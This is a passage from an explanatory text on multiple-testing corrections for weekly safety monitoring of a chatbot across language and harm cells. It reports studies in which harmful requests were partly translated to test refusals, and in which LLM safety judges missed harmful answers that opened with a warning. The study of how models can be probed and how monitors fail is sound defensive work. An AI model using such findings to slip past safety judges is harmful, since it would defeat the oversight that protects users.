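| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
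| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

The fifth p-value is the last to pass, so BH raises five alarms. These include one for the third cell, although its p-value of 0.016 is above its own threshold of 0.015.

To see why, suppose the company raises an alarm for every p-value at or below some cut-off t. Even if all ten cells were unchanged, it would expect at most 10 × t false alarms. Dividing this by the number of alarms raised gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. At a cut-off of 0.016, the estimate is 0.16 false alarms out of three, or 5.3%, which is just too high. At 0.024, it is 0.24 out of five, or 4.8%. At 0.041, it is 0.41 out of six, or 6.8%. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure picks the cut-off that yields the most alarms while keeping this estimate at or below α. Here that cut-off is 0.024, and the thresholds in the table are only a way of finding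 it. The alarm at 0.016 is kept too, since it would make no sense to drop it while keeping the one at 0.024, which has weaker evidence.

The third cell's alarm depends on the fourth and fifth p-values. If both had been 0.03, BH would have raised alarms only for the first two cells, even though the third cell's own data were the same.

The direction of the search also affects the number of alarms. With BH's thresholds but Holm's rule of stopping at the first failure, the list would also have ended after two alarms. Hochberg (1988), in *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, did the reverse, using Holm's thresholds but searching for the last p-value that passes. This procedure controls the FWER under some restrictions on how the tests depend on one another, and it also gives two alarms on the ten p-values. BH always raises at least as many alarms as Hochberg's procedure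 because BH's thresholds are never lower.

Benjamini and Hochberg first tried their method on a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The doctors had compared the treatments on 15 outcomes without any correction, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. They claimed that one treatment lowered mortality, based on a p-value of 0.0095 for deaths in hospital. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 leaves only three findings, about allergic reactions and bleeding. BH also keeps the mortality finding, because its p-value is below the fourth threshold of 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013. Benjamini and Hochberg conclude that the mortality claim now has adequate support. That goes a little far, since BH's guarantee covers the list as a whole, and the mortality result has the weakest evidence of the four.

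The gap between BH and Holm's procedure can be larger on longer lists of p-values. Hemerik applied both to 279 p-values from data on property sales and got 58 significant results with BH and 36 with Holm's procedure.

### Why the share of false alarms stays below the level

The estimate in the last section explains the idea behind BH, but it doesn't prove that BH controls the false discovery rate, because the company chooses the cut-off after seeing the data. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof for independent tests.

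Let R be the number of alarms. Each false alarm adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so the FDR is the sum, over all unchanged cells, of the average amount each one adds. Take one unchanged cell with p-value P, and let R′ be the number of alarms BH would raise if P were replaced by zero. R′ has two useful properties:

- If the cell raises an alarm, R′ equals R. Lowering a p-value that has already passed does not change the length of the list. In the example, replacing 0.016 with zero still gives five alarms.
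- R′ depends only on the other cells' p-values, so it is independent of P.

The cell is therefore on a list of r alarms exactly when R′ = r and P is at or below r × α/m. Given that R′ = r, the probability of this is at most r × α/m. When it happens, the cell adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. The r cancels, and the cell adds at most α/m on average, however long the list is. Adding up the m₀ unchanged cells gives

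FDR ≤ m₀ × α/m.

This also explains why BH's thresholds rise in equal steps. A cell on a list of ten counts a tenth as much as a cell on a list of one, so it can have ten times the chance of being listed.

The factor m₀/m is the share of true null hypotheses. If half the cells have risen, BH at 0.05 keeps the FDR at or below 2.5%. The proof assumes independent tests, but Wang also proves the bound for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. The FDR equals the bound when the unchanged cells' p-values can take any value between 0 and 1, and it is lower for the grid's whole-number counts.

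With an FDR of 5%, the share of false discoveries in a weekly list can still reach 10% or more in up to half of all weeks.

The BH rule predates Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 paper. According to *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010), a statistician called Eklund used it in the early 1960s for another purpose. Benjamini and Hochberg note that Simes suggested it in 1986, and that Hommel then showed that it does not control the FWER when some of the null hypotheses are false. Their 1995 paper introduced the false discovery rate, which the rule does control.

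BH also delays alarms, because the company can't raise any until it has the whole batch of p-values, as Sargsyan (2025) points out in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, a paper on automated research systems that test one hypothesis after another. Bonferroni's threshold is known in advance, so if a cell had twelve failures by Wednesday, the company could raise an alarm that day.

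### The three procedures on the grid

On the grid, Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0000025 takes twelve failures, because eleven have a p-value of 0.0000083.

Holm's procedure differs little from Bonferroni in practice here. After 1,000 alarms, its threshold is 0.05/19,000, or 0.0000026, and a cell still needs twelve failures to raise an alarm. Eleven failures would be enough only after almost 14,000 cells had raised alarms.

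BH's p-value threshold is 0.0000025 multiplied by the number of alarms, so with ten alarms it is 0.000025. Since failures come in whole numbers, the number of failures needed for an alarm falls in steps. One cell with twelve failures is enough for an alarm. The number needed drops to eleven if at least four cells have eleven or more failures, and to ten if at least 19 cells have ten or more. The corresponding minimums are 95 cells for nine failures, 439 for eight, and 1,814 for seven.

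How much BH gains over Bonferroni depends on these requirements. The table gives the averages for different numbers of cells with a tripled failure rate, assuming the cells are independent.

| Cells with a tripled rate | BH's usual alarm threshold | Real rises found by BH | Real rises found by Bonferroni | False alarms from BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 failures | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 11 or 12 failures | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
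| 1,000 | 9 failures | 153 | 20 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 7 failures | 1,968 | 100 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 7 failures | 3,937 | 201 | 45 |

With ten failing cells, the two procedures are almost identical, because four cells with eleven or more failures are very unlikely. With 1,000, BH finds more than seven times as many as Bonferroni. (The false alarms fall in the last row because fewer unchanged cells are left to produce them.)

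If the update triples the rate of dangerous medical advice only in the Portuguese cell, that cell has a 2% chance of raising an alarm under either procedure. If it also triples the rate in 999 other cells, the Portuguese cell's chance under BH rises to 15%. BH is therefore most useful when a failure is widespread, which is also when a global average is most likely to show it.

Benjamini and Hochberg expect BH to gain more power over other methods when more of the null hypotheses are false. Their simulations used between 4 and 64 tests, and at least a quarter of the null hypotheses were always false, whereas perhaps only one cell in a thousand has changed on a monitoring grid. The power of every method in the simulations, including BH, fell as the number of tests grew.

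The company can raise BH's level instead. At 0.2, a cell needs eleven failures to raise an alarm on its own, but the threshold drops to ten if at least five cells have that many. If the failure rate tripled in 100 cells, BH would then find about ten of them instead of four, along with about two false alarms. The chance of a false alarm in a quiet week would rise from 3% at the stricter level to 15%, which adds little work for a reviewer who can check several alarms a week.

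Commercial software can automate BH, though not always for the comparisons this company needs. Statsig's *Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, a help page for a tool that runs online experiments, describes how the software finds the largest threshold that its p-value meets and uses it as the significance level for all metrics. For the ten p-values, that level would be 0.025. A customer can apply the correction across metrics, across versions of a product, or across both together. But the software doesn't apply it when a customer breaks a metric down by a property of its users, such as their language, so a company that monitored its segments this way would be testing them without correction.

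### Storey's adaptive version

The proof above shows that BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, where π₀ is the share of null hypotheses that are true, so BH is stricter than necessary when π₀ is below 1. If the company knew π₀, it could run BH at the higher level α/π₀ and still keep the FDR at or below α. John Storey's adaptive version estimates π₀ from the p-values.

The estimate relies on the fact that the p-values of unchanged cells are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of failing cells gather near zero. Above some value λ, say 0.5, nearly all the p-values should therefore belong to unchanged cells, and a share 1 − λ of the unchanged cells should be there. *False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests* (2022) gives the estimate as

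π₀ ≈ (number of p-values above λ + 1) / ((1 − λ) × m),

and states that BH with this correction still controls the FDR when the tests are independent. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious and keeps it from being zero.

Two of the ten p-values in the example are above 0.5, so the estimate is 3/(0.5 × 10) = 0.6. The company then runs BH at 0.05/0.6, or 0.083. This raises the sixth threshold from 0.030 to 0.050, so the cell at 0.041 also triggers an alarm, bringing the total to six, the same as with no correction.

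Ten tests are too few to make this estimate reliable. If the eighth p-value had been 0.55 instead of 0.35, the estimate would have been 0.8 and the sixth alarm would have disappeared, even though neither p-value is evidence that the eighth cell has changed.

The grid has enough cells for a stable estimate, but its p-values are not spread evenly because they come from small failure counts. A cell with two failures, the expected number, has a p-value of 0.59, and 68% of unchanged cells have two or fewer. With λ at 0.5, the formula assumes that only 50% of unchanged cells have p-values above λ, so it estimates the share of unchanged cells at about 135%. Using that estimate would make the procedure stricter than ordinary BH. The company can avoid this by setting λ to one of the possible p-values, such as the 0.594 for two failures. Cells whose failure rates have fallen also inflate the estimate,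 since they add p-values near 1.

With λ at 0.594 and 100 tripled cells, the estimate is 0.995, and the level rises only from 0.05 to 0.0502. The alarm threshold stays the same, and even with 1,000 or 5,000 tripled cells the level rises too little to lower it by a whole failure. With 10,000, the estimate is 0.52 and the level almost doubles. The threshold then falls from seven failures to six, and the company finds 55% of the rises instead of 39%. But in such a week the total number of failures on the grid has doubled from 40,000 to 80,000, so the company would know that something was badly wrong before testing any cells.

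Storey's version is therefore worth using when a large share of the null hypotheses is false, as in an experiment where many comparisons are likely to show an effect. For weekly monitoring, where most cells don't change, ordinary BH works just as well and has one fewer setting to get wrong.

### A multilingual safety study that failed Holm's correction

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of procedure can matter in AI safety research. The researchers tested whether a chatbot's refusals depend on which part of a harmful request is in another language. They split each request into the words that ask for help and the words that name the harmful act, then translated one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the rest in English. After filtering, 190 harmful requests remained. Another language model judged whether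 each answer was a refusal.

Six tests were chosen before the main data were collected, three each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. For each model, one test compared the two placements of Spanish, another did the same for Chinese, and the third tested whether the effect differed between the languages.

In three of the four placement tests, the models refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when the asking words were translated than when the harmful act was. The p-values come from the requests where the model refused one version but not the other. Gemini in Spanish had 14 of these, and in 12 it refused only the version with the translated asking words. If placement made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.013. The p-value was also 0.013 for DeepSeek in Spanish and was 0.021 for Gemini in Chinese. DeepSeek in Chinese showed practically no effect.

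All three placement p-values are well below 0.05, but none is significant after Holm's correction. The smallest of the six p-values, for the difference between languages on DeepSeek, remains significant with an adjusted value of 0.002. The next is 0.013, which Holm's procedure multiplies by five, the number of tests remaining. The result, 0.065, is above 0.05, so the procedure stops. The other two placement results would be 0.052 and 0.064 using their own multipliers, but an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it, so all three are 0.065.

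All three would have been significant under BH. Its threshold for the fourth of six p-values is 4 × 0.05/6, or 0.033, and the fourth p-value is 0.021. Zhou and colleagues do not report this calculation, but they do report both corrections for the larger family of all 46 tests in the main analysis, where the two procedures differ even more. The adjusted p-value for the two Spanish results is 0.414 under Holm and 0.037 under BH. These figures imply that the two results were 15th and 16th on the sorted list. Holm's procedure multiplied their p-values by 32, the number of tests remaining at that point, while BH multiplied them by 46/16, or just under 3. The Chinese result on Gemini was just short of significance under BH, at 0.0515.

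The choice of correction depends on what the researchers want to claim. To claim that every reported effect is real, they need Holm's correction, and Zhou and colleagues correctly said that these three fail it. BH would be better for a company that only wanted to know which language combinations to examine next. Placement may still have an effect when a result fails the correction. For Gemini in Spanish, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 9.1 percentage points, so the effect could be large enough to matter.

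The result also depended on the judge. When a second language model judged the same answers, the two Spanish results were significant after Holm's correction for six tests, with adjusted p-values of 0.017 and 0.025. The two judges agreed on about 98% of refusals, but when a test depends on only 14 requests, a few different labels can change the result.

Zhou and colleagues then ran the same requests through two more models. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost everything, wherever the translation was. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the asking words were in Spanish, with a split of 28 to 2. This effect remained significant after Holm's correction over twelve tests on all four models, with an adjusted p-value of 0.00001. They still call it exploratory because they added the model after seeing the main results.

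## Correlated alarms and faulty measurement

The figures so far assume that the 20,000 cells vary independently and that the screen labels every conversation correctly. Neither assumption holds for a deployed chatbot. Correlated cells produce false alarms in bursts, and an unreliable screen can produce alarms when the chatbot has not changed.

Failures in different cells can rise and fall together for several reasons. One conversation can count as both dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm, which adds a failure to two cells. If the company also tests totals, such as all Portuguese traffic, each total overlaps with the cells it contains. Every cell depends on the same model and the same screen, which is usually a classifier or a language model acting as a judge, so an update to either can change all the cells on the same day. Outside events can also affect many cells at once,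 as when a disease outbreak brings more medical questions in every language or a holiday changes who is online.

Medical researchers also have to deal with dependent tests. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) note that dependent tests are more common in practice than independent ones. Their example is a cancer trial that compared 18 outcomes, including several kinds of fracture, in the same patients.

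### When all the cells move together

In the most extreme case, all 20,000 cells share one p-value in any given week. Suppose that no failure rate has risen and that the shared p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. BH's last threshold is 0.05, so every cell raises an alarm if the shared p-value is at or below 0.05. The company sees no alarms in 95% of weeks and 20,000 in the other 5%. Because every alarm is false, the FDR equals the chance of any alarm, which is exactly 5%, the intended limit.

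The company would find it very hard to staff the response. An average of 1,000 false alarms a week, at ten minutes each, is enough work for about four people. But they would have nothing to review for most of the year, and then about 3,300 hours of work in each of two or three weeks.

Weaker correlation produces a milder version of this effect. Suppose the cells form 200 blocks of 100, all cells in a block have the same failure count, and the company raises an alarm for any cell that reaches nine failures. The average is still about five false alarms a week, but about 95% of weeks have none and most of the others have 100.

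A team in this position needs enough reviewers for an ordinary week and a separate plan for a burst of alarms. In a burst, the reviewers should first look for something the alarms have in common, such as a release or a change to the judge, before they read individual cells. They also shouldn't treat the number of alarms as a measure of the strength of the evidence, because in the extreme case 20,000 alarms provide no more evidence than one.

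### Positive dependence and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence, but the original proof for BH assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that BH also works under a weaker condition, which they call positive regression dependency on a subset (PRDS).

Roughly, the condition requires that a high failure count in an unchanged cell never makes high counts elsewhere less likely. The formal version concerns events that remain true if p-values go up, such as "BH raises fewer than ten alarms". In the version Wang uses, P(A | Pₖ ≤ x) must never fall as x rises, for every such event A and every unchanged cell k with p-value Pₖ. If the test statistics are jointly normal, it is enough that no unchanged cell's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. The theorem also covers whole-number counts like those on the grid.

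Most of the shared causes above push cells in the same direction, so positive dependence is a reasonable assumption for much of the grid. But it can fail when the judge must put each harmful conversation into a single category. If the judge's choice between self-harm and medical advice varies from week to week, one count rises when the other falls.

Without the condition, the FDR could be higher than planned. As in BH's proof, a false alarm on a list of r alarms adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. The worst case is that each unchanged cell always appears on the shortest list its p-value allows. A p-value between (r − 1) × α/m and r × α/m then puts it on a list of exactly r alarms. That range has probability α/m, so it contributes α/m × 1/r on average. Adding up every r and all m₀ unchanged cells gives

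FDR ≤ (m₀/m) × α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) runs BH with α divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the FDR at or below α however the tests depend on one another. For 20,000 tests the sum is about 10.5, so the company would run BH at 0.0048 instead of 0.05.

For the ten p-values worked through earlier, the sum is 2.93 and BY's thresholds start at 0.0017 and 0.0034. BY raises only one alarm, for the smallest p-value, 0.0002. BH raised five, and Bonferroni raised two even though it controls a stricter error rate. On the grid, BY's p-value threshold exceeds Bonferroni's only when there are at least eleven alarms. A company that expects only a few alarms and can't assume positive dependence would therefore do better with Bonferroni.

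The full correction is probably unnecessary for most monitoring. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the joint distribution that reaches the worst case as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". They also note that for two negatively correlated normal test statistics, the error rate only slightly exceeds its target level.

### E-values and the e-BH procedure

Another way to handle unknown dependence is to replace the p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis.

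For the Portuguese cell, the company could calculate an e-value by dividing the probability of this week's count under a fivefold rise by its probability at the baseline rate. With x failures, the Poisson formula gives an e-value of 5ˣ/2,981, which is 0.008 for two failures, 5.2 for six and about 409,500 for thirteen.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, propose a version of BH for these numbers, called e-BH:

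1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the last position k where the e-value is at least m/(α × k).
3. Raise an alarm for that cell and for every cell with a larger e-value.

The proof is shorter than BH's. If there are R alarms, each has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), which means that 1/R is at most αE/m. Each false alarm adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so the proportion is at most the sum of αE/m over all unchanged cells. The expected value of each E is at most 1, which gives

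FDR ≤ m₀ × α/m.

The proof needs no assumption about dependence, because expected values always add.

On the grid, m/α is 400,000, so a cell needs thirteen failures to raise an alarm by itself. The table shows how many cells must reach a given count before each procedure raises alarms at that count.

| Alarm at | Cells needed under BH | Cells needed under BY | Cells needed under e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|
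| 13 failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 failures | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 11 failures | 4 | 35 | 25 |
| 10 failures | 19 | 195 | 123 |
| 9 failures | 95 | 996 | 611 |

If the failure rate tripled in 1,000 otherwise independent cells, BY would find about 41 of the rises and e-BH about 43, compared with 153 for BH. Protecting against every kind of dependence therefore means missing almost three quarters of the rises BH would find. The loss also depends on which e-value the company chooses. If it based the e-value on a tripling instead of a fivefold rise, a cell would need sixteen failures to raise an alarm by itself.

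Wang and Ramdas recover some of this power by "boosting", which multiplies the e-values by a factor calculated from their distribution under the null hypothesis. On the grid, the factor is only about 1.15 under arbitrary dependence. If the company assumes positive dependence, the factor rises to about 6.5, and e-BH then needs the same numbers of cells as BH in every row of the table. The lost power therefore comes almost entirely from not assuming positive dependence. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) also cites a proof that any procedure that controls the FDR, including BH, is a form of e-BH with suitable e-values.

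E-BH also makes it easy to calculate the effect of a mistaken baseline. If the e-values of unchanged cells average 1.1 instead of 1, the FDR limit rises from 5% to 5.5%. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that only the total of these e-values matters, so low values in some cells can offset high values in others. Some e-values are more sensitive to the baseline than others. If the expected number of failures in every cell is 2.2 instead of 2, the average of 5ˣ/2,981 is about 2.2, and the FDR limit rises to 11%.

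A simpler e-value is x/2, the observed count divided by the expected count. Its average would rise only to 1.1, and it remains valid even if one user causes a cluster of failures by repeating the same request. But it is far too weak for the grid, because a cell would need 800,000 failures to raise an alarm by itself and has only 20,000 conversations.

According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the company can choose any list of S cells and keep the FDR guarantee if every e-value on the list is larger than m/(αS). This does not work with p-values. The guarantee also extends to e-processes, which are e-values the company updates as data arrive.

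In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues tested e-BH on AI systems. They used language models to propose patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as how often a model writes summaries of more than 100 words. Without a statistical check, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false on average, depending on the method. The researchers then used half the queries to find patterns and half to test them with e-BH. This brought the FDR close to its 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, both because e-BH is strict and because fewer queries were left for the search.

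### Real changes that are not failures of the chatbot

BY and e-BH address only false alarms that arise by chance. The company can also get an alarm because the measured rate really has risen for a reason other than a fault in the chatbot. During a disease outbreak, for example, the share of conversations with dangerous medical advice may rise only because more users ask medical questions. The company may still want to respond, but it would be wrong to blame the latest release.

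The screen itself can also cause a real change in the measured rate. Failures on the grid are so rare that a very small error is enough. If an updated judge wrongly flags one more conversation in every 10,000, the Portuguese cell gains two flags a week, which doubles its measured failure rate.

Suppose this happens in all 800 Portuguese cells. If the alarm threshold is nine failures, about 17 of these cells raise an alarm that week, compared with about five of the other 19,200. A stricter threshold would prevent many of these 17 alarms, but it would also miss real failures of the same size. More data would not help either, because the measured rate really has doubled and each further week strengthens the evidence of an increase.

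A constant error in the judge causes fewer false leads than a changing one, because the company measures the baseline with the same judge. The error can change even if the judge stays the same. For example, a new release of the chatbot may write in a style that the judge handles less well.

### How often judges err, by language and by harm

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety bodies from several countries. They gave harmful and harmless prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's rules). A third model classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people then checked the classifications.

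The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages, including English. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and this was the most common cause of disagreement.

In Japanese, the reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them. It missed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. The judge never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so its errors made both models look safer than they were. In Kiswahili, however, it also rejected some acceptable answers.

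Missed failures reduce the power of every later test. If the judge caught only half of the failures in the Portuguese cell, it would flag an average of one a week instead of two. To keep the false alarm probability as low as it was with a threshold of nine, the company would have to lower the threshold to seven. The chance of detecting a tripling of the failure rate would then fall from 15% to 3%. If a release made the chatbot add more warnings, the judge might miss even more failures, and the measured rate might fall while the chatbot became more dangerous.

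These figures are only a rough guide to current systems, because the models are old and most languages had a single test run and few reviewers. The Japanese team also notes that the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, the answers themselves differed in over 80% of cases, so a company can't assume that an alarm in Japanese is just a mistake by the judge.

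The type of harm matters too. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same 356 English question-and-answer pairs, then repeated the test with translations into five other languages (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*). Of the pairs, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence and other overt harms.

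They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether an answer was safe, the six judges scored between 0.42 and 0.61 for overt harms, depending on the language. For advice and automated decisions, they scored between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language. (The French and Farsi scores for these topics are identical on all six criteria, which may be a copying error.)

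The judges still gave the same verdict on advice and decisions in at least 74% of comparisons, because most of them called nearly everything safe. Two judges that each approve 95% of answers will agree about 90% of the time even if each picks which answers to approve at random. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable, especially when failures are as rare as they are on the grid.

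Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, calling most of the advice and decisions unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A company that replaced one of the other judges with this one could see its measured failure rate for regulated advice jump suddenly. The study had no human labels, so it shows that the judges apply different standards but not which judge is right.

### An empirical null

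The first remedy is to estimate from the grid how much unchanged cells vary. Bradley Efron developed this approach, called an empirical null, for studies with thousands of tests. Most cells do not change in a typical week, so the company can fit a distribution to the low and middle counts and calculate p-values from it instead of from the Poisson distribution.

Clustered failures can cause many more false alarms than a Poisson model predicts. Suppose the average is two failures per cell, but repeated requests from the same users raise the variance from 2 to 3. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered events, about six unchanged cells a week will have twelve or more failures, compared with 0.03 under the Poisson distribution. Bonferroni's guarantee would fail because p-values calculated from the Poisson distribution would be far too small.

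The company could detect the problem without looking at the extreme cells, because about 3,950 cells would have no failures, compared with the 2,707 that the Poisson distribution predicts. After fitting the wider distribution, the company would need eighteen failures in a cell, instead of twelve, to raise a single alarm. This would prevent the excess false alarms but make a localized failure much harder to detect.

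An empirical null also assumes that most cells in the grid are healthy. If a bad release raised every cell's failure rate by half, the fitted distribution would shift up with the cells and none would look unusual. The company should therefore test the total number of failures separately against its historical baseline, because the release would raise that total from 40,000 to 60,000.

### Human relabelling

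People who speak Portuguese need to check the judge's work to find out why that language alone had 17 alarms, because an empirical null for the whole grid would not explain it. Vij and colleagues conclude that human oversight remains necessary and recommend that several reviewers work without seeing each other's labels or the judge's.

In the Portuguese example, the judge's weekly flags rise from 1,600 to 3,200 across the 800 cells. Reviewers could relabel a random sample of 200 of these 3,200. If they confirm about half, the estimated number of real failures is still 1,600, with a margin of about 220 either way, and the judge is the likely cause of the rise. If they confirm nearly all of them, the chatbot probably did get worse. The sample must come from all flagged Portuguese conversations, not just those in cells that raised alarms, because those cells have unusually high counts.

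Random relabelling is much less useful for finding failures that the judge missed. Even if the judge missed half of all failures, 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain only 0.1 missed failures on average. A set of deliberately difficult prompts works better, since the Japanese test found 81 failures among 400 answers. The company can also save a set of labelled answers and run the judge on it after every judge update. Since the answers stay the same, any change in the verdicts comes from the judge. But new releases of the chatbot still need fresh examples, since an old set won't show how the judge handles a new style of answer.

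Human labels contain errors too. In the Korean part of the joint test, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The company should have more than one person label each doubtful case and should measure how often the reviewers agree.

### Merging alarms that share a cause

Once the reviewers know that one judge update caused the 17 Portuguese alarms, they can merge them into a single incident. This saves work, but the FDR guarantee applies to the original list of cells, not the merged one. Suppose the week has 22 alarms, 17 from the judge update and five due to chance. The measured rate really rose in the 17 cells, so only the other five alarms are false, or 23% of the list. After merging, the list has one real incident and five false alarms, so 83% of its entries are false.

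A company that wants a guarantee about incidents must define its groups before it sees the data and then test each group as a whole. E-values make this fairly simple, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on each other. The company could average the e-values of all the cells in each language and run e-BH on the 25 averages.

Merging alarms can also hide a localized failure. If the chatbot began giving dangerous medical advice in one Portuguese cell in the same week as the judge update, that cell's alarm would be merged into the larger incident. The company should rerun the corrected judge on that week's Portuguese conversations and repeat the tests. Any cell that still raises an alarm needs its own investigation.

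## Testing along a hierarchy of categories, languages and segments

A company that defines its groups before it sees the data can also use them to decide which cells to test. In top-down testing, it first tests each of the 40 harm categories as a whole, then tests the 500 cells inside a category only if the category signals. In a week when three categories signal, it runs 40 + 3 × 500 = 1,540 tests instead of 20,000. With fewer tests, each one needs less evidence for an alarm, so the company may detect smaller rises. But it doesn't test the cells in the other 37 categories, so it may miss a localized failure there.

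### Yekutieli's procedure

Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology*, arranges the hypotheses in a tree and runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) on one family at a time:

1. Run BH at level q on the top family, here the 40 categories.
2. For each category that signals, run BH at the same level q on the cells inside it.
3. If the tree has more levels, continue downwards in the same way. Stop wherever a family yields no alarm.

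The company tests more families as it goes down but never lowers q. The FDR still stays under control because each new family costs an alarm higher up. If all the tests are independent, the FDR over both levels together is approximately

q × (alarms + families tested) / (alarms + 1).

Suppose three categories and 12 of their cells raise alarms. There are then 15 alarms in four families, including the top one, so the factor is 19/16 and a q of 5% gives an FDR of about 5.9%. The factor is always below 2, because every family except the top one needs an alarm to open it. To turn the approximation into a bound, the company has to multiply it by a constant that is below 1.44 and usually close to 1, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*. The FDR is therefore always below 2.88q, whatever the size and shape of the tree.

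This bound counts a category alarm and the cell alarms under it as separate discoveries. A reviewer who reads only the most specific alarms has a shorter list, but usually a larger share of it is false, because category alarms are more often real. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) gives an example in which one of six alarms is false. Dropping the three that have a more specific alarm beneath them leaves three alarms, one of which is false. For such a list, Yekutieli's bound also grows with the number of levels. With two levels it is 4q times the same constant, so the company would run BH at about 0.0125 to keep the FDR at 5%.

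The procedure works best when failures are concentrated in one category. Suppose an update triples the failure rate in 50 of the 500 medical advice cells. The category's expected total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 failures, so the procedure will almost certainly select it using the first week's data. The company then tests the category's cells on the second week's data. At a level of 0.0125, a single cell triggers an alarm at eleven failures, or at ten if two cells reach that number. The company would detect about five of the 50 increases that week, compared with one or two if it ran BH at 0.05 on the whole grid.

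Goldstein, Korol and Reiner-Benaim (2014), in *Two-Stage Genome-Wide Search for Epistasis*, found a similar gain in genetics. To find pairs of genes that act together, they first tested widely spaced markers, then examined the regions around the promising ones more closely. In their simulations, this search was substantially more powerful than testing every pair.

The example uses two weeks of data because Yekutieli's proof requires each category's test to be independent of the tests on its cells, and a total calculated from the same week's cells is not. The company can accept a week's delay or rely on simulations, cited by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the FDR also stays under control when the dependence is weak. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) offers alternative procedures for several kinds of dependence.

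### Correcting for the choice of categories

A company that chooses categories and tests their cells on the same data has to correct for the choice. Suppose nothing is wrong on the grid, and the head of safety picks the three categories with the most extreme cells and applies a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 within each. Each category has only a 2.3% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary week, but the three chosen are the ones most likely to have one, so on average about 30% of them would contain a false alarm.

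Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, correct for selecting R of m families by testing the hypotheses inside each selected family at level q × R/m instead of q. With 3 of 40 categories selected, the level is 0.05 × 3/40 = 0.00375. In the example, this reduces the share of selected categories with a false alarm from 30% to about 1%.

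The proof resembles the one for BH. The method controls the average error over the R selected families, so each selected family has a weight of 1/R. Testing a family at level qR/m keeps its expected error at or below qR/m. The R cancels, so each family contributes at most q/m, and the m families together contribute at most q. The error can be the chance of a false alarm, the share of alarms that are false, or one of several other measures.

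This argument requires the p-values in different families to be independent, although those within a family may depend on each other if the test used there allows it. It also requires a "simple" selection rule, meaning that a selected family's p-values can change without changing the number of families selected, as long as that family stays selected. Bonferroni and BH meet this second condition, but Storey's adaptive version of BH does not. For the chatbot, independence between categories is harder to satisfy, because one conversation can count as a failure in two categories.

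The guarantee covers the share of false alarms averaged over the selected categories, which can differ greatly from the FDR of the combined list. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected categories. Thirty-six have one alarm each, all real, and each of the other four has ten alarms, five of them false. The average share of false alarms per category is 5%, but 20 of the 76 alarms on the combined list are false, or 26%. The average is useful to a team that reads only its own category, but it would mislead a head of safety who reads all the alarms.

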